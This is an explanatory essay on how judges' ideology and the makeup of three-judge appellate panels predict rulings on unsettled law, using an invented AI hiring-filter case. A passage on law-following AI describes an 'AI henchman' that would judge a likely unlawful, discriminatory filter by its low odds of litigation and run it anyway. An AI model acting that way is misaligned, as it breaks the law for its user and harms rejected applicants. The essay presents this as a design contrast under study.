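# Judicial ideology and panel composition in predicting how unsettled law will be resolved

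## What it means to ask who will decide

Presidents appoint US federal judges, and since the 1940s political scientists have studied how well the judges' politics predict their votes. The question matters most when the law is unsettled, meaning that no binding decision or clear text supplies an answer and competent lawyers disagree. Lawyers have long wanted to know which judges will hear their cases. Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, now have to consider whether these agents should try to find out too. Nearly all the evidence comes from US federal courts, and it may not apply in countries that choose their judges differently.

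Suppose a company has 2,000 applications for a scheduling job, half from women and half from men. A manager asks an AI agent to run them through a filter and send the best 200 to a recruiter. The filter scores each résumé by how closely it resembles those of past employees who stayed at least three years. It has no field for sex, but it lowers the score for long gaps in work history, which are more common among the women in this pool. As a result, 8 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men get through.

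Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute against job discrimination. Under it, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately screens out one sex, even if nobody intended that result. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer has a defence if the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. This company can show that high scorers tend to stay longer, but it can't explain why a gap in someone's work history should matter to scheduling. In this invented case, no court of appeals has decided whether a correlation alone satisfies the statute.

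To judge whether the filter is lawful, the agent would need the facts above, the text of the statute and the older decisions on employment tests. A careful human lawyer would read the same material and answer "probably" or "probably not". The lawyer would then quite likely ask where a rejected applicant would sue and who sits on the court there.

### The path of a federal case

The applicant would start in one of the 94 district courts. These are the trial courts, which U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* describes as finding the facts and applying the law to them. One judge presides, and the ruling decides the dispute between the parties but binds hardly anyone else. A district judge's decision is not binding precedent even on the same judge in a different case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Other judges "are free to disagree with it", according to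 the Seventh Circuit's *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010).

Whoever loses may appeal, and the court of appeals must take the case. There are thirteen of these courts, twelve of which cover regions known as circuits. They range in size from six judges on the First Circuit to twenty-nine on the Ninth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The judges seldom all sit together. Under the governing statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, they hear appeals in panels of three, one of whom may be a visitor from another court. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, assembled about 440,000 published appellate decisions going back to 1892 and found that 94.5 percent had exactly three judges.

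Two of a panel's three judges can decide an appeal. Under the "law of the circuit," a rule every federal court of appeals follows, the first published panel decision on a question generally binds all district courts in that circuit and all later panels (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, 2026). So if a case about the hiring filter reaches a panel, two judges may settle the question for every employer in several states.

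Asking who will decide a case means asking which judges will sit on the panel. Six judges can form 20 different panels of three, and twenty-nine can form 3,654. Courts draw these panels only roughly at random, although scholars long assumed the draws were fully random. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) collected more than 10,000 panels from the twelve regional circuits between 2008 and 2013. They simulated over a billion random panels from the same judges and compared how Republican appointees were spread across the real and simulated panels. Several circuits departed from chance in ways that affected the ideological balance of panels. Chilton and Levy were about 97 percent confident that chance alone could not explain the overall pattern.

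They did not suspect anyone of rigging the panels. Courts work around holidays and recusals, honour the preferences of semi-retired senior judges, and avoid giving one judge three hard weeks in a row. *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Levy 2017) reports much the same from interviews with thirty-five judges and senior administrators in five circuits. The people who set the calendar tried to mix the judges up, but they also weighed collegiality and efficiency, and no two courts did it alike. For the company with the filter, this means that nobody can name the panel on the day the manager gives the order.

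After a panel decides a case, a majority of the circuit's active judges may vote to rehear it en banc, which means before all of them or, on the largest courts, a large group of them. This is rare. Only 1.8 percent of the decisions that Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec collected came from more than three judges. Under the appellate rules that the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent to Congress, en banc rehearing "is not favored", and a party petitioning for it must point to a conflict with the court's own decisions, with the Supreme Court or with another circuit, or else to a question of exceptional importance. The first appellate ruling on AI hiring filters would have no earlier ruling on the same point to conflict with, so a petition would probably have to rest on exceptional importance.

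The Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind the whole country, and it chooses nearly all of its own cases. In its 2024 Term, parties filed 3,856 cases and the justices heard argument in 73, according to the Congressional Research Service. Often around 70 percent of the docket involves an apparent conflict between lower courts, so an early ruling on a new question is less likely to attract review because other circuits have not yet had the chance to disagree. The first panel's ruling may well remain the law in its circuit for years.

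*Mobley v. Workday* shows how loosely these courts bind one another. Workday sells hiring software that, by its own count, more than 11,500 organisations use. Job applicants in California allege that its screening tools discriminate by age and, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported, against Black and disabled applicants. One dispute was whether the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants sue over disparate impact. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had each ruled en banc that it does not, but in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that it does (HR Dive, 2026).

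Lin was free to depart from the rulings from Chicago and Atlanta, which do not bind a judge in San Francisco. A 2017 decision from her own district had favored applicants, and she agreed with it, though it didn't bind her either. She was also persuaded by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that eight months later, in November, Workday asked her to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then.

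### Theories of how judges vote

If two judges can settle a question for a circuit, a theory of how judges vote helps predict the answer. According to the attitudinal model, the best-known such theory in political science, judges, especially Supreme Court justices, vote according to their policy preferences as applied to the facts of the case.

Accounts of the attitudinal model usually start with *The Roosevelt Court* (1948), by the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett. Franklin Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices of that period, yet they dissented from one another remarkably often. Pritchett tabulated who sided with whom in the divided cases and found blocs ranging from left to right. In *The Judicial Mind* (1965), Glendon Schubert measured these differences by placing justices and cases as points on common scales. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth stated the theory most fully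 in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (1993). Spaeth had also built the database of Supreme Court votes that much later work relies on.

Hiring practices illustrate the mechanism. They can be ranked from harmless to harsh, with a typing test for typists at one end and a rule that excludes nearly all women for no reason anyone can give at the other. Each judge has a point in this ranking beyond which a practice becomes intolerable, and it tends to come earlier for liberal judges than for conservative ones. A judge votes to strike down a challenged practice if it lies past that point, and the opinion, with its citations, is written afterwards.

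Segal and Spaeth built the theory around the Supreme Court because its justices serve for life, seldom want another office, answer to no higher court, and pick their cases, so few easy ones reach them. Appeals judges also serve for life, but a higher court can reverse them, some hope for promotion to it, and they must hear whatever appeals arrive, including many with only one plausible answer. We therefore need evidence from the appeals courts, not just the theory, to know whether ideology predicts their judges' votes as well as it predicts the justices' votes.

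In the legal model, judges decide cases by text, precedent and what they can learn of a statute's purpose. Most judges would describe their own work in much the same way. Under this model, judges considering the filter will study the words "business necessity", compare the filter with the tests in older cases, and agree if those materials favour one side. The model predicts less when the materials are evenly balanced. Judges may then split, but the model gives no reason for them to split by party.

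Law and politics are hard to separate here because presidents choose judges partly for their method of reading statutes. If Republican appointees more often stop at the literal text and Democratic appointees more often ask what Congress was trying to achieve, the two groups will disagree about the filter along party lines even though every judge is sincerely interpreting the law. Vote counts alone can't easily distinguish this from the attitudinal explanation. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to forecast the ruling, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the forecast reveals anything about the law.

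The strategic model, like the attitudinal one, assumes that judges want certain outcomes, but adds that they anticipate how others will respond. Walter Murphy set out the idea in *Elements of Judicial Strategy* (1964), and Lee Epstein and Jack Knight developed it in *The Choices Justices Make* (1998). A judge who wants to condemn the filter outright may expect a colleague to dissent, the full court to rehear the case, or the Supreme Court to reverse. That judge might instead hold only that this company's evidence fell short, without ruling on other filters.

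The attitudinal, legal and strategic models make different predictions when a panel's membership changes. If a conservative replaces one liberal judge and the rest of the panel stays the same, the attitudinal model predicts that the vote from that seat may flip, while the legal model in its simple form predicts no change. If the liberal judge stays and the two colleagues are replaced, the attitudinal model predicts that the judge's vote will stay the same. The strategic model predicts that it may change, because the judge has new people to persuade and a different dissent to fear. Few scholars today hold any of these theories in its pure form. Preferences probably have the most influence on unsettled questions, since a judge of any politics has good reason to follow a binding precedent.

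### Law, rulings and consequences

Some lawyers would say that once the agent has forecast the vote, it has found the law. This view, the prediction theory of law, goes back to an 1897 lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice. Holmes held that "a legal duty so called is nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court. On this view, telling the company that it has a duty not to run the filter means telling it what courts will do if it runs the filter.

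Proposals for law-following AI have given the theory a new use. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines the term as AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the fullest case for building them. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's goals. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they think the argument is strongest for agents that exercise government power, so a private company's hiring filter is not their central case. They leave open how an agent should proceed when the law is unclear, with predicting how courts would rule as one option.

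Any such agent has to distinguish whether the filter is lawful, whether a court will hold it lawful, and whether anything will happen to the company for running it. A lawyer who has read everything could believe that the filter breaks the statute and still, having seen who sits on the appeals court, put the chance that a panel would agree at 40 percent. The lawyer might also put the chance that this filter ever reaches a panel at 2 percent, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and most disputes that do arise end in settlement. Together, these estimates imply a risk of less than 1 percent that an appeals court will rule against the company. A company can also face consequences when the courts find its filter lawful, since it may spend years and a great deal of money in court before it wins.

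An AI henchman would look at the last figure, add in whatever else a lawsuit might cost, and run the filter. A law-following agent is supposed to care about the first question, whatever the odds of getting caught. Knowing the judges' politics bears most directly on the 40 percent, which the lawyer might lower to 20 for a panel of three conservatives or raise to 70 for three liberals. On a strict reading of Holmes, the lawyer's opinion that the filter is unlawful should change with those numbers. On the view that the law is whatever the statute and the precedents require, it should not, because announcing the panel doesn't change whether the filter is lawful.

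## Measuring a judge's ideology

A lawyer who puts the applicant's chances at 20 percent before "three conservatives" has already classified the judges. Nobody can observe ideology directly, so researchers infer it from who chose the judge, which candidates the judge gave money to, what lawyers think of the judge's work, and how the judge has voted. They use this evidence to place each judge on a scale from liberal to conservative.

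The labels follow American political usage. Dumas sets out the usual conventions in *Detecting Ideology in Judicial Language*. A liberal ruling favours the defendant in a criminal case, the government in a regulatory dispute, and the plaintiff in a civil suit against a corporation. If an appeals court ruled for an applicant the hiring filter had rejected, researchers would record the decision as liberal.

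### Evidence available at appointment

The easiest measure to obtain is the party of the president who appointed the judge, which is public for practically every federal judge. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec could identify it for 99.8 percent of the panel seats in their collection of appellate decisions. But it has only two values, so a moderate and an ideologue appointed by the same president get the same score. It also works only when the parties divide along modern liberal and conservative lines. In the same data, appointees of the two parties barely differed by that standard before about 1960.

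Some judges lean the opposite way from what the appointing president's party would suggest. *An Expert-Sourced Measure of Judicial Ideology* (Cope 2025) describes how Bill Clinton put Richard Tallman, a Republican lawyer, on the Ninth Circuit as part of a deal in which a Republican senator stopped blocking three other nominees. Tallman later voted conservative in 69 percent of en banc cases. John Minor Wisdom, whom the Republican Dwight Eisenhower appointed to the Fifth Circuit, helped to expand the civil rights of Black Southerners and had a reputation as one of the most progressive judges in the country.

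Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover introduced a finer measure for Supreme Court justices in 1989. They collected newspaper editorials about each nominee from the weeks before the Senate voted, and coded each paragraph by whether it described the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative. A nominee's score is the share of paragraphs coded liberal minus the share coded conservative, so it ranges from 1 if every paragraph was liberal to −1 if every paragraph was conservative. The method is confined to justices because newspapers seldom write editorials about nominees to lower courts.

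A Segal-Cover score also never changes, even if the justice's voting does. Harry Blackmun, a Nixon appointee, began on the right of the Court and retired as one of its most liberal members. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, compared the scores with the career voting records of 29 justices. The correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) was 0.63 in civil rights cases but only 0.33 in cases on federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Editorial writers apparently predicted nominees' views on some subjects much better than on others.

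Micheal Giles, Virginia Hettinger and Todd Peppers estimated appeals judges' ideology from the politicians behind their appointments. By a custom called senatorial courtesy, presidents consult senators of their own party from the state where a seat falls vacant. Political scientists had already scored those senators from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on votes in Congress. If only one of the state's senators belongs to the president's party, the new judge gets that senator's score. If both do, the judge gets their average, and if neither does, the judge gets the president's own score.

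*The Judicial Common Space* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) adopted these scores and placed Supreme Court justices on the same scale. Epstein and colleagues have since extended the data, which now run from 1953 through 2024. Christina Boyd applied the method to district judges, which helps when one sits on an appeals panel as a visitor.

The method still attributes a politician's views to the judge. It makes Wisdom a moderate conservative, and Tallman a moderate liberal because Washington had a Democratic senator. Judges who owe their seats to the same politician get the same score. Senatorial courtesy has also weakened. Howard and Hughes, in *Revisiting Senatorial Courtesy and the Selection of Judges*, estimated the ideology of 475 circuit judges from their votes and found that senators' power to constrain the president's choice peaked in the 1960s and has eroded since. Nancy Scherer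 dates the change earlier, arguing that Kennedy and Johnson were already bypassing Southern senators to keep segregationists off the bench. Even so, Scherer told Epstein and colleagues, a senator's score may reflect the pool of lawyers a president picks from in that state.

The senator-based scores take extra work, but Fischman and Law (2009) found in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* that the scores predicted actual votes only slightly better than the appointing president's party did.

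Adam Bonica and Maya Sen instead score judges by their own campaign donations. They use records since 1979 to place donors and candidates on one scale, so a lawyer who gave only to liberal Democrats lands on the left. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found such scores for the judges in 93 percent of panel seats since 1971. Unlike the senator-based scores, these can distinguish between two judges chosen by the same president and senators. But some lawyers give to please a client or a senator, and federal judges may not donate to candidates, so their donation records end at appointment. Bonica and other colleagues also scored judges by the average donation-based score of their law clerks, assuming that judges hire people who think like them. These scores lean left because recent law graduates do.

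### The judgement of lawyers

Cope's Jurist-Derived Judicial Ideology Scores (JuDJIS) are based on comments from lawyers who have appeared before a judge, and who know things that appointment records don't contain. The comments come from the *Almanac of the Federal Judiciary*, a reference work that has used survey firms since 1985 to ask lawyers about each federal judge. The lawyers answer anonymously and in their own words. A typical round covers eight to ten lawyers per judge, some of them former clerks.

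Cope listed the phrases of two to nine words that recur in the comments on ideology and kept 2,176 of them. Three law students then rated each phrase from −3 (extremely liberal) to 3 (extremely conservative) or marked it as irrelevant to ideology. They marked more than half as irrelevant. Where phrases overlap, only the longest counts, so "harsh sentencer" does not affect the score of a judge whom a lawyer called "not a particularly harsh sentencer". A judge's score is the average over all comments, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

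The published scores cover appeals judges from 1990 on and can change with new surveys. Wisdom scores among the most liberal 1 percent, and Tallman scores as a moderate conservative. The lawyers' comments about Richard Posner, a Seventh Circuit judge with libertarian views, fall into two groups, one moderate and one conservative. His average falls where few of the lawyers would have put him, which is a problem for any scale with only one dimension.

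Cope tested four measures on 414 en banc decisions from 1990 to 2023. The test was how often, given one conservative vote and one liberal vote picked at random, the judge who cast the conservative vote had the more conservative score. A measure with no predictive value would get 50 percent. JuDJIS got 73.6, the Judicial Common Space 67.5, the president's party 67.2 and the clerk-based scores 64.5. The difference between the Judicial Common Space and the president's party is well within chance, which agrees with what Fischman and Law had found. JuDJIS also did best, though less decisively, on a larger set of ordinary panel decisions.

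JuDJIS has an advantage over the party of the appointing president, which was fixed before the judge's first case, because it draws on lawyers who have watched the judge rule. But different lawyers rate different judges, what lawyers call moderate may change from one decade to another, and a judge who joined the court last month has no score.

### Scores made from votes

Martin and Quinn's scores, the standard ones for the Supreme Court, use nothing but the justices' votes. The underlying idea is that the two possible outcomes of a case each have a position on the liberal to conservative line, and a judge tends to vote for the nearer one. The tendency is not a certainty, so the model gives a probability. For a liberal vote it can take this form:

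P(liberal vote) = Φ(βθ − α)

Here θ is the judge's position, with higher numbers more liberal. β measures how sharply the case divides liberals from conservatives. α is the case's tilt, with higher values making every judge less likely to cast a liberal vote. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers give probabilities near 0.

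Suppose the hiring filter comes before two judges, one at θ = 1 and one at θ = −1, and the case has β = 1 and α = 0. The first judge votes for the rejected applicant with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, and the second with probability Φ(−1), or 0.16. If β is 0.1 instead, the probabilities become 0.54 and 0.46, and knowing the judges' ideology barely helps predict their votes. If the case also strongly favors the applicant, with α = −2, both judges vote for the applicant about 97 or 98 percent of the time. Votes in easy cases like this one reveal almost nothing about a judge's politics.

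The tilt matters in divided cases too. If the company had shown exactly why gaps in work history matter to scheduling, α might have risen to 1 while β stayed at 1. The liberal judge's probability would then be 0.50 and the conservative's 0.02.

Both case numbers, α and β, follow from where the outcomes lie. If the liberal outcome is at L, the conservative one is at C, and a judge's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance from the judge, then comparing the two squared distances gives β = 2(L − C) and α = L² − C². Outcomes at 0.25 and −0.25 produce the β of 1 and α of 0 in the example, and a judge exactly midway between them has even odds of voting for either. As the two outcomes move closer together, β shrinks because judges have less to disagree about.

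Martin and Quinn model the vote to reverse the lower court, add α where the formula above subtracts it, and put conservatives at the positive end. Because they model reversals, nobody has to label a ruling liberal or conservative beforehand. They estimated every θ, β and α together from 3,450 divided decisions between 1953 and 1999, leaving out unanimous ones because those can't separate one justice from another. Since the model would fit equally well with left and right swapped, they fixed the direction with starting assumptions about nine justices, for instance that William O. Douglas was far to the left and Clarence Thomas far to the right.

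Martin and Quinn's model also lets a justice's position change over time. Each term's position is the previous term's position plus a random step, usually a small one. If the steps were zero, the model would assume that justices never change, and if they were unlimited, it would treat each term as though a new person had taken the seat. With modest steps, the scores clearly show Blackmun's move from right to left. Martin and Quinn now publish scores for every justice from the October 1937 term through the October 2024 term, and *Provisional Data Report*, by Epstein, Martin and Nelson, includes scores for the 2025 term.

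The method suits the Supreme Court because the same nine people vote on nearly every case. An appeals judge sits with two colleagues at a time, and judges in different circuits almost never vote on the same case, so their votes are much harder to compare.

To put justices and appeals judges on one scale, Epstein and colleagues converted the Martin-Quinn scores, which have no upper or lower limit, to a scale that runs from −1 to 1. They based the conversion on a small sample of fifteen justices whose appointing presidents had been free to choose whomever they liked, assuming that such justices start out ideologically close to the president. Their formula is (2/π) × arctan(0.461 × MQ − 0.1736), where MQ is the Martin-Quinn score. A score of 4, near the conservative extreme, becomes 0.66, and a score of −6 becomes −0.79. As a check, they compared the senator-based scores of twelve justices who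 had earlier sat on appeals courts with the same justices' converted first-term scores, and found a correlation of 0.75.

### Predicting votes from votes

To show that political attitudes cause votes, a researcher needs a measure of attitudes that doesn't come from the same votes. Suppose a judge votes liberal in eight of ten employment cases, and a researcher scores the judge as liberal because of those votes. The score will match eight of the ten votes, but it would match just as many if the judge had decided each case by coin toss and happened to get the same results. To avoid this problem, Segal and Cover used newspaper editorials to measure attitudes.

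Forecasters, by contrast, want to predict the judge's next vote, and past votes are ordinary evidence for that. Whatever caused the eight liberal votes, they help predict the vote in the eleventh case as long as the same cause still applies.

The votes used to measure a judge's ideology have to come before the vote being predicted, and a forecaster can easily break this rule without noticing. Martin and Quinn's model smooths each justice's estimated ideology over time, so votes from 2011 help determine the published score for 2010. To test whether the scores would have predicted the 2010 votes, a researcher has to rerun the model using only votes through 2009.

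The old cases should also resemble the new one. Twenty votes on hiring tests would help a good deal in predicting a judge's vote on the filter, more than twenty votes on prison sentences would. Ten votes of any kind can easily mislead by chance, so a forecaster should adjust an estimate based on a short record towards the average for judges of the same party. A record also reflects the precedents a judge had to follow. Someone who has spent a career in a circuit with precedents that favour employees will have cast many liberal votes that the law more or less required, and would look more conservative after the same career elsewhere.

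### Labelling a ruling

Apart from Martin and Quinn's approach, most of this research requires someone to label each decision liberal or conservative. For appeals courts, the standard source of these labels has been the Songer database, named after the political scientist Donald Songer. People coded a sample of about 23,000 published opinions from 1925 to 2002 for it, using a codebook that bases the label on the subject of the case and who won. For example, a taxpayer's win in a federal tax case is coded as conservative, regardless of who the taxpayer is.

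Rules for coding decisions as liberal or conservative reduce discretion but don't resolve every awkward case. If an environmental group challenges a regulation as too weak and loses, the result could be coded as conservative because the environmentalists lost or as liberal because the regulation survived. Labour cases are similarly difficult, since a union may be defending workers against management in one case and itself against one of its own members in the next.

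Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec used an open-weight language model from Alibaba to extend this coding to all of the roughly 440,000 opinions in their collection, which runs to the end of 2025. They took the texts from two public archives and matched the judges to official biographies. Running the model took about a week and cost about $3,000. They estimate that people paid the minimum wage would have needed more than 100 years of full-time work and $1.5 million to do the same coding.

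They asked the model to identify the subject of the case, the party whose interest mattered under the codebook, whether that party had brought the appeal, and whether the court affirmed or reversed. A short program then worked out the direction of the ruling from those answers. If a taxpayer appealed and the court reversed, the taxpayer won, and the program recorded a conservative decision. The instructions avoided the words "liberal" and "conservative". They didn't ask the model directly whether a ruling was liberal because, in their tests, its political associations tended to override the codebook.

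The model and the human coders agreed on a decision's direction about 80 percent of the time. Agreement reached 93 percent in criminal cases, where coders need only decide whether the defendant won, and 85 percent in civil rights cases, the category that probably fits the hiring filter best. In labour cases it was 67 percent. Not every mismatch is the model's mistake. Compared with the federal courts' administrative records, the model identified the outcome of appeals correctly 88.9 percent of the time and the human coders 88.3 percent. But people who coded the same 250 cases agreed with one another on direction more closely than the model agreed with people, so the machine coding probably adds some error of its own.

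Errors of this size can hide a good part of a real difference between judges. Suppose Democratic appointees vote liberal in 60 percent of a set of cases and Republican appointees in 40 percent, and a coder flips one label in five at random. The recorded rates become 56 and 44 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The loss would be smaller if some of the mismatches were human errors, and it could be larger or smaller if the mistakes clustered in particular kinds of case, as they do in labour law. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec applied formal corrections for such errors and found that their main conclusions held.

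Even an accurate label leaves out most of what a court did. A panel could rule for the rejected applicant because no filter may rely on correlation alone, or because this company kept poor records, and both decisions would be coded as liberal. As Dumas points out, later courts follow the reasoning in an opinion, which the label does not record. Truscott and Romano (2025), in *Judicial Ideology as Text*, avoid the labels and estimate ideology from the wording of judges' opinions.

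### Choosing a measure

For a circuit judge who took office last month, the appointing president's party is the sensible place to start. The senator-based score will rarely improve on it, though it is useful for comparing the judge with Supreme Court justices. Donations the judge made while in practice can help separate a moderate from a partisan. Spending half an hour on news coverage of the nomination is also worthwhile, and in Tallman's case would have revealed the deal.

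For a judge with fifteen years on the same court, JuDJIS has the best record of the measures Cope compared. The forecaster should use the surveys that came before the case. If the judge has also voted in a few dozen job discrimination cases, the forecaster should give those votes at least as much attention, because a general score averages over criminal appeals and tax disputes that have little to do with a hiring filter.

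For a sitting justice, the Martin-Quinn score from the most recent completed term is the obvious choice. A new justice has no votes on the Court to score, so the forecaster has to rely at first on the Segal-Cover score and, if the justice came from an appeals court, on their record there.

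## How well ideology predicts one judge's vote

Segal-Cover scores come from newspaper editorials rather than votes, so they allow a fair test of the attitudinal model. In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Segal and Cover (1989) scored every justice from Earl Warren (joined 1953) to Anthony Kennedy (joined 1988) and compared the scores with the share of civil liberties cases in which each justice voted liberal. The correlation was 0.80, so the scores account for about 64 percent of the variation in that share.

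*Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited* (Segal, Epstein and colleagues, 1994) added thirteen justices and economic cases, such as those on unions and business regulation. For appointees from Eisenhower to the first President Bush, the correlation between ideology and votes was still 0.80 in civil liberties cases and 0.62 in economic ones. For the Roosevelt and Truman appointees, it was only 0.46 and 0.39.

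Two justices account for much of the weak civil liberties result. William O. Douglas had run the Securities and Exchange Commission so fairly that even the *Wall Street Journal* called him a moderate. His score implied liberal votes in 54 percent of civil liberties cases, but he voted liberally in 88 percent. Robert Jackson's score implied 66 percent, and his actual rate was 40. Without these two the correlation rises to 0.72, but dropping the worst misses after seeing them will improve almost any result. Segal and colleagues also point out that editorials of the time were scarce and seldom mentioned civil liberties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the editorials did discuss economics and the correlation for economic cases was even weaker.

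These correlations describe whole careers. For the later appointees, the line that best fits the civil liberties data is:

Predicted liberal share = 51.03 + 25.2 × score

Ruth Bader Ginsburg's score of 0.36 gives a 60 percent chance of a liberal vote. A forecaster who knew nothing else would have predicted a liberal vote in her next case and expected to be wrong two times in five. Even for a justice whom every editorial called liberal, the predicted chance is only 76 percent. The peculiarities of individual cases average out over hundreds of them, so a score can rank justices well and still be a weak guide to a particular vote. *Measuring political preferences*, an audit of the scores, recommends them for career totals in civil liberties cases and urges caution about other uses.

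### Dissenters and precedent

A justice who votes in line with a precedent may simply agree with it. To find out whether precedent itself influences votes, Segal and Spaeth (1996) studied justices who had dissented from landmark decisions. If the Supreme Court rules six to three that a correlation alone cannot justify a hiring filter, the six justices in the majority will probably vote against the filter in the next similar case, whether or not they care about precedent. If one of the three dissenters also votes against it, the earlier ruling has probably changed that justice's vote.

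Justices who dissented when a precedent was set seldom followed it later. Segal and Spaeth examined 346 later votes by dissenters, and in 90.8 percent of them the justice kept to the earlier view, according to Rosenberg in *Justice's Illusion*. Feldman notes in *Empirical SCOTUS* that none of the fifteen justices followed precedent more than a third of the time. Spaeth and Segal (1999), in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, extended the test over the Court's whole history and found much the same, except that precedent had a slight influence in the least prominent cases. Bartels (2009), in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*, gives Spaeth and Segal's figure for dissenters who later followed precedent as 12 percent.

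The test is hard for the legal model to pass because justices feel most strongly about landmark cases, and no rule obliges the Supreme Court to follow its own decisions. Appeals judges are required to follow Supreme Court precedent, so the 12 percent figure can't be applied to the lower courts.

It can also be hard to say whether a justice has followed a precedent. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), Sandra Day O'Connor, Kennedy and David Souter said they were upholding the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*. They also threw out its trimester framework and allowed a 24-hour waiting period that an earlier decision had forbidden. Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that he had always thought the trimester framework was just as central as the part they kept.

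Some justices have followed precedent over their ideological leanings. John Roberts dissented when the Court struck down a Texas abortion law in 2016. Four years later he voted to strike down a similar Louisiana law, writing that he still thought the first case was wrongly decided but that like cases should be treated alike. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), Elena Kagan voted to keep a precedent that let states convict defendants without a unanimous jury, although the usual liberal vote would have favoured the defendant.

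Feldman found 54 cases between 2005 and 2020 in which the Court reviewed a precedent, and in 22 of them the Court overturned it. In those 22 cases, every conservative justice voted to overturn more often than any liberal justice did. Over all the cases, Kagan voted to overturn least often, just over a third of the time, and Neil Gorsuch most often, three-quarters of the time, though hePARTICIPATED in only a dozen. Schultz and Bourgault (2025) likewise find that the Roberts Court's Republican appointees have voted to reject constitutional precedents far more often than its Democratic appointees, and they attribute this to a lack of respect for precedent.

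The counts don't establish that, because Republican appointees held the majority throughout, and a majority has the most reason to reopen precedents it dislikes. A liberal majority revisiting conservative precedents might well produce the opposite figures. The relevant test is whether a justice will defend a precedent from the other side. In *How Supreme Court Justices Respond to Litigant Requests*, a study of 44 cases in which the Court considered overturning a precedent, ten of thirteen justices voted to uphold more than half the time, but only four of the thirteen (William Brennan, John Paul Stevens, Kennedy and Souter) supported precedent across ideological lines.

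### Pooling the studies

Research on judges outside the U.S. Supreme Court is scattered across many courts and decades. One meta-analysis combined the results of 84 studies of party and voting in American courts, drawn from literature published between 1959 and 1998. Democratic judges voted more liberally than Republican judges in every broad category of case and court. The corrected estimate of the relationship's strength was 0.615, on the same scale as a correlation, so party would explain 38 percent of the variation in how liberally judges vote.

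The 0.615 figure comes from 22 estimates based on about 32,000 of the collection's roughly 223,000 votes. Across the full collection, the average correlation was 0.277, which corresponds to 8 percent of the variation. The 22 estimates used regression, which isolates the influence of party by holding other things constant, such as the region or the facts of the case. They also counted unanimous decisions. Studies that counted unanimous decisions but reported a plain correlation between party and vote averaged only 0.111, or about 1 percent of the variation.

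There is a further reason to doubt the 0.615. To put the regression results on the scale of a correlation, the meta-analysis used this formula:

r = √(t² / (t² + df))

Here t is the size of the party effect relative to its margin of error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is normally close to the number of observations. The conversion gave 0.826 for one study of about 10,000 appeals court votes. If df was near 10,000, t must have been about 147, which is implausibly large for yes-or-no votes. The conversion probably exaggerated some results, and this study supplied 90 percent of the votes behind the regression figure for the courts of appeals.

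The 0.111 figure is the better guide for someone who knows a judge's party and little else. If half the judges are Democrats and half of all votes are liberal, it means Democrats vote liberal about 56 percent of the time and Republicans about 44 percent. The gap is probably wider now, because many of the pooled studies used votes from the 1950s and 1960s, when the parties' appointees had only begun to diverge.

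Studies that leave out unanimous decisions find a much stronger link between ideology and votes, because they drop cases in which appointees of both parties vote the same way. Among the plain correlations, those from studies of divided decisions averaged 0.282. Suppose one Democratic and one Republican appointee both vote in 100 cases. They agree in 80, voting liberal in 40 and conservative in 40. In the other 20 they split, and the Democratic appointee casts the liberal vote in 16. Across all 100 cases, the Democratic appointee votes liberal 56% of the time and the Republican appointee 44%, but in the split cases alone the figures are 80% and 20%.

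| | Democrat votes liberal | Republican votes liberal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 divided cases | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| All 100 cases | 56% | 44% | 12 points |

Both rows are correct, but nobody knows beforehand which cases will divide the court, so a forecaster who relies on the first row's 60-point gap also needs a way to predict disagreement. A forecaster can, however, know beforehand that the law is unsettled. Competent lawyers already disagree about the hiring filter, which makes a split more likely than in a routine appeal, so the gap between the parties should fall between the two rows.

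### Does the law hold judges back?

Something other than politics seems to decide most cases, and the simplest evidence is how often judges with different politics agree. A count from the 1960s found that at least 84 percent of decisions in the federal courts of appeals were unanimous, and another found that 71 percent of Supreme Court decisions between 1889 and 1959 were.

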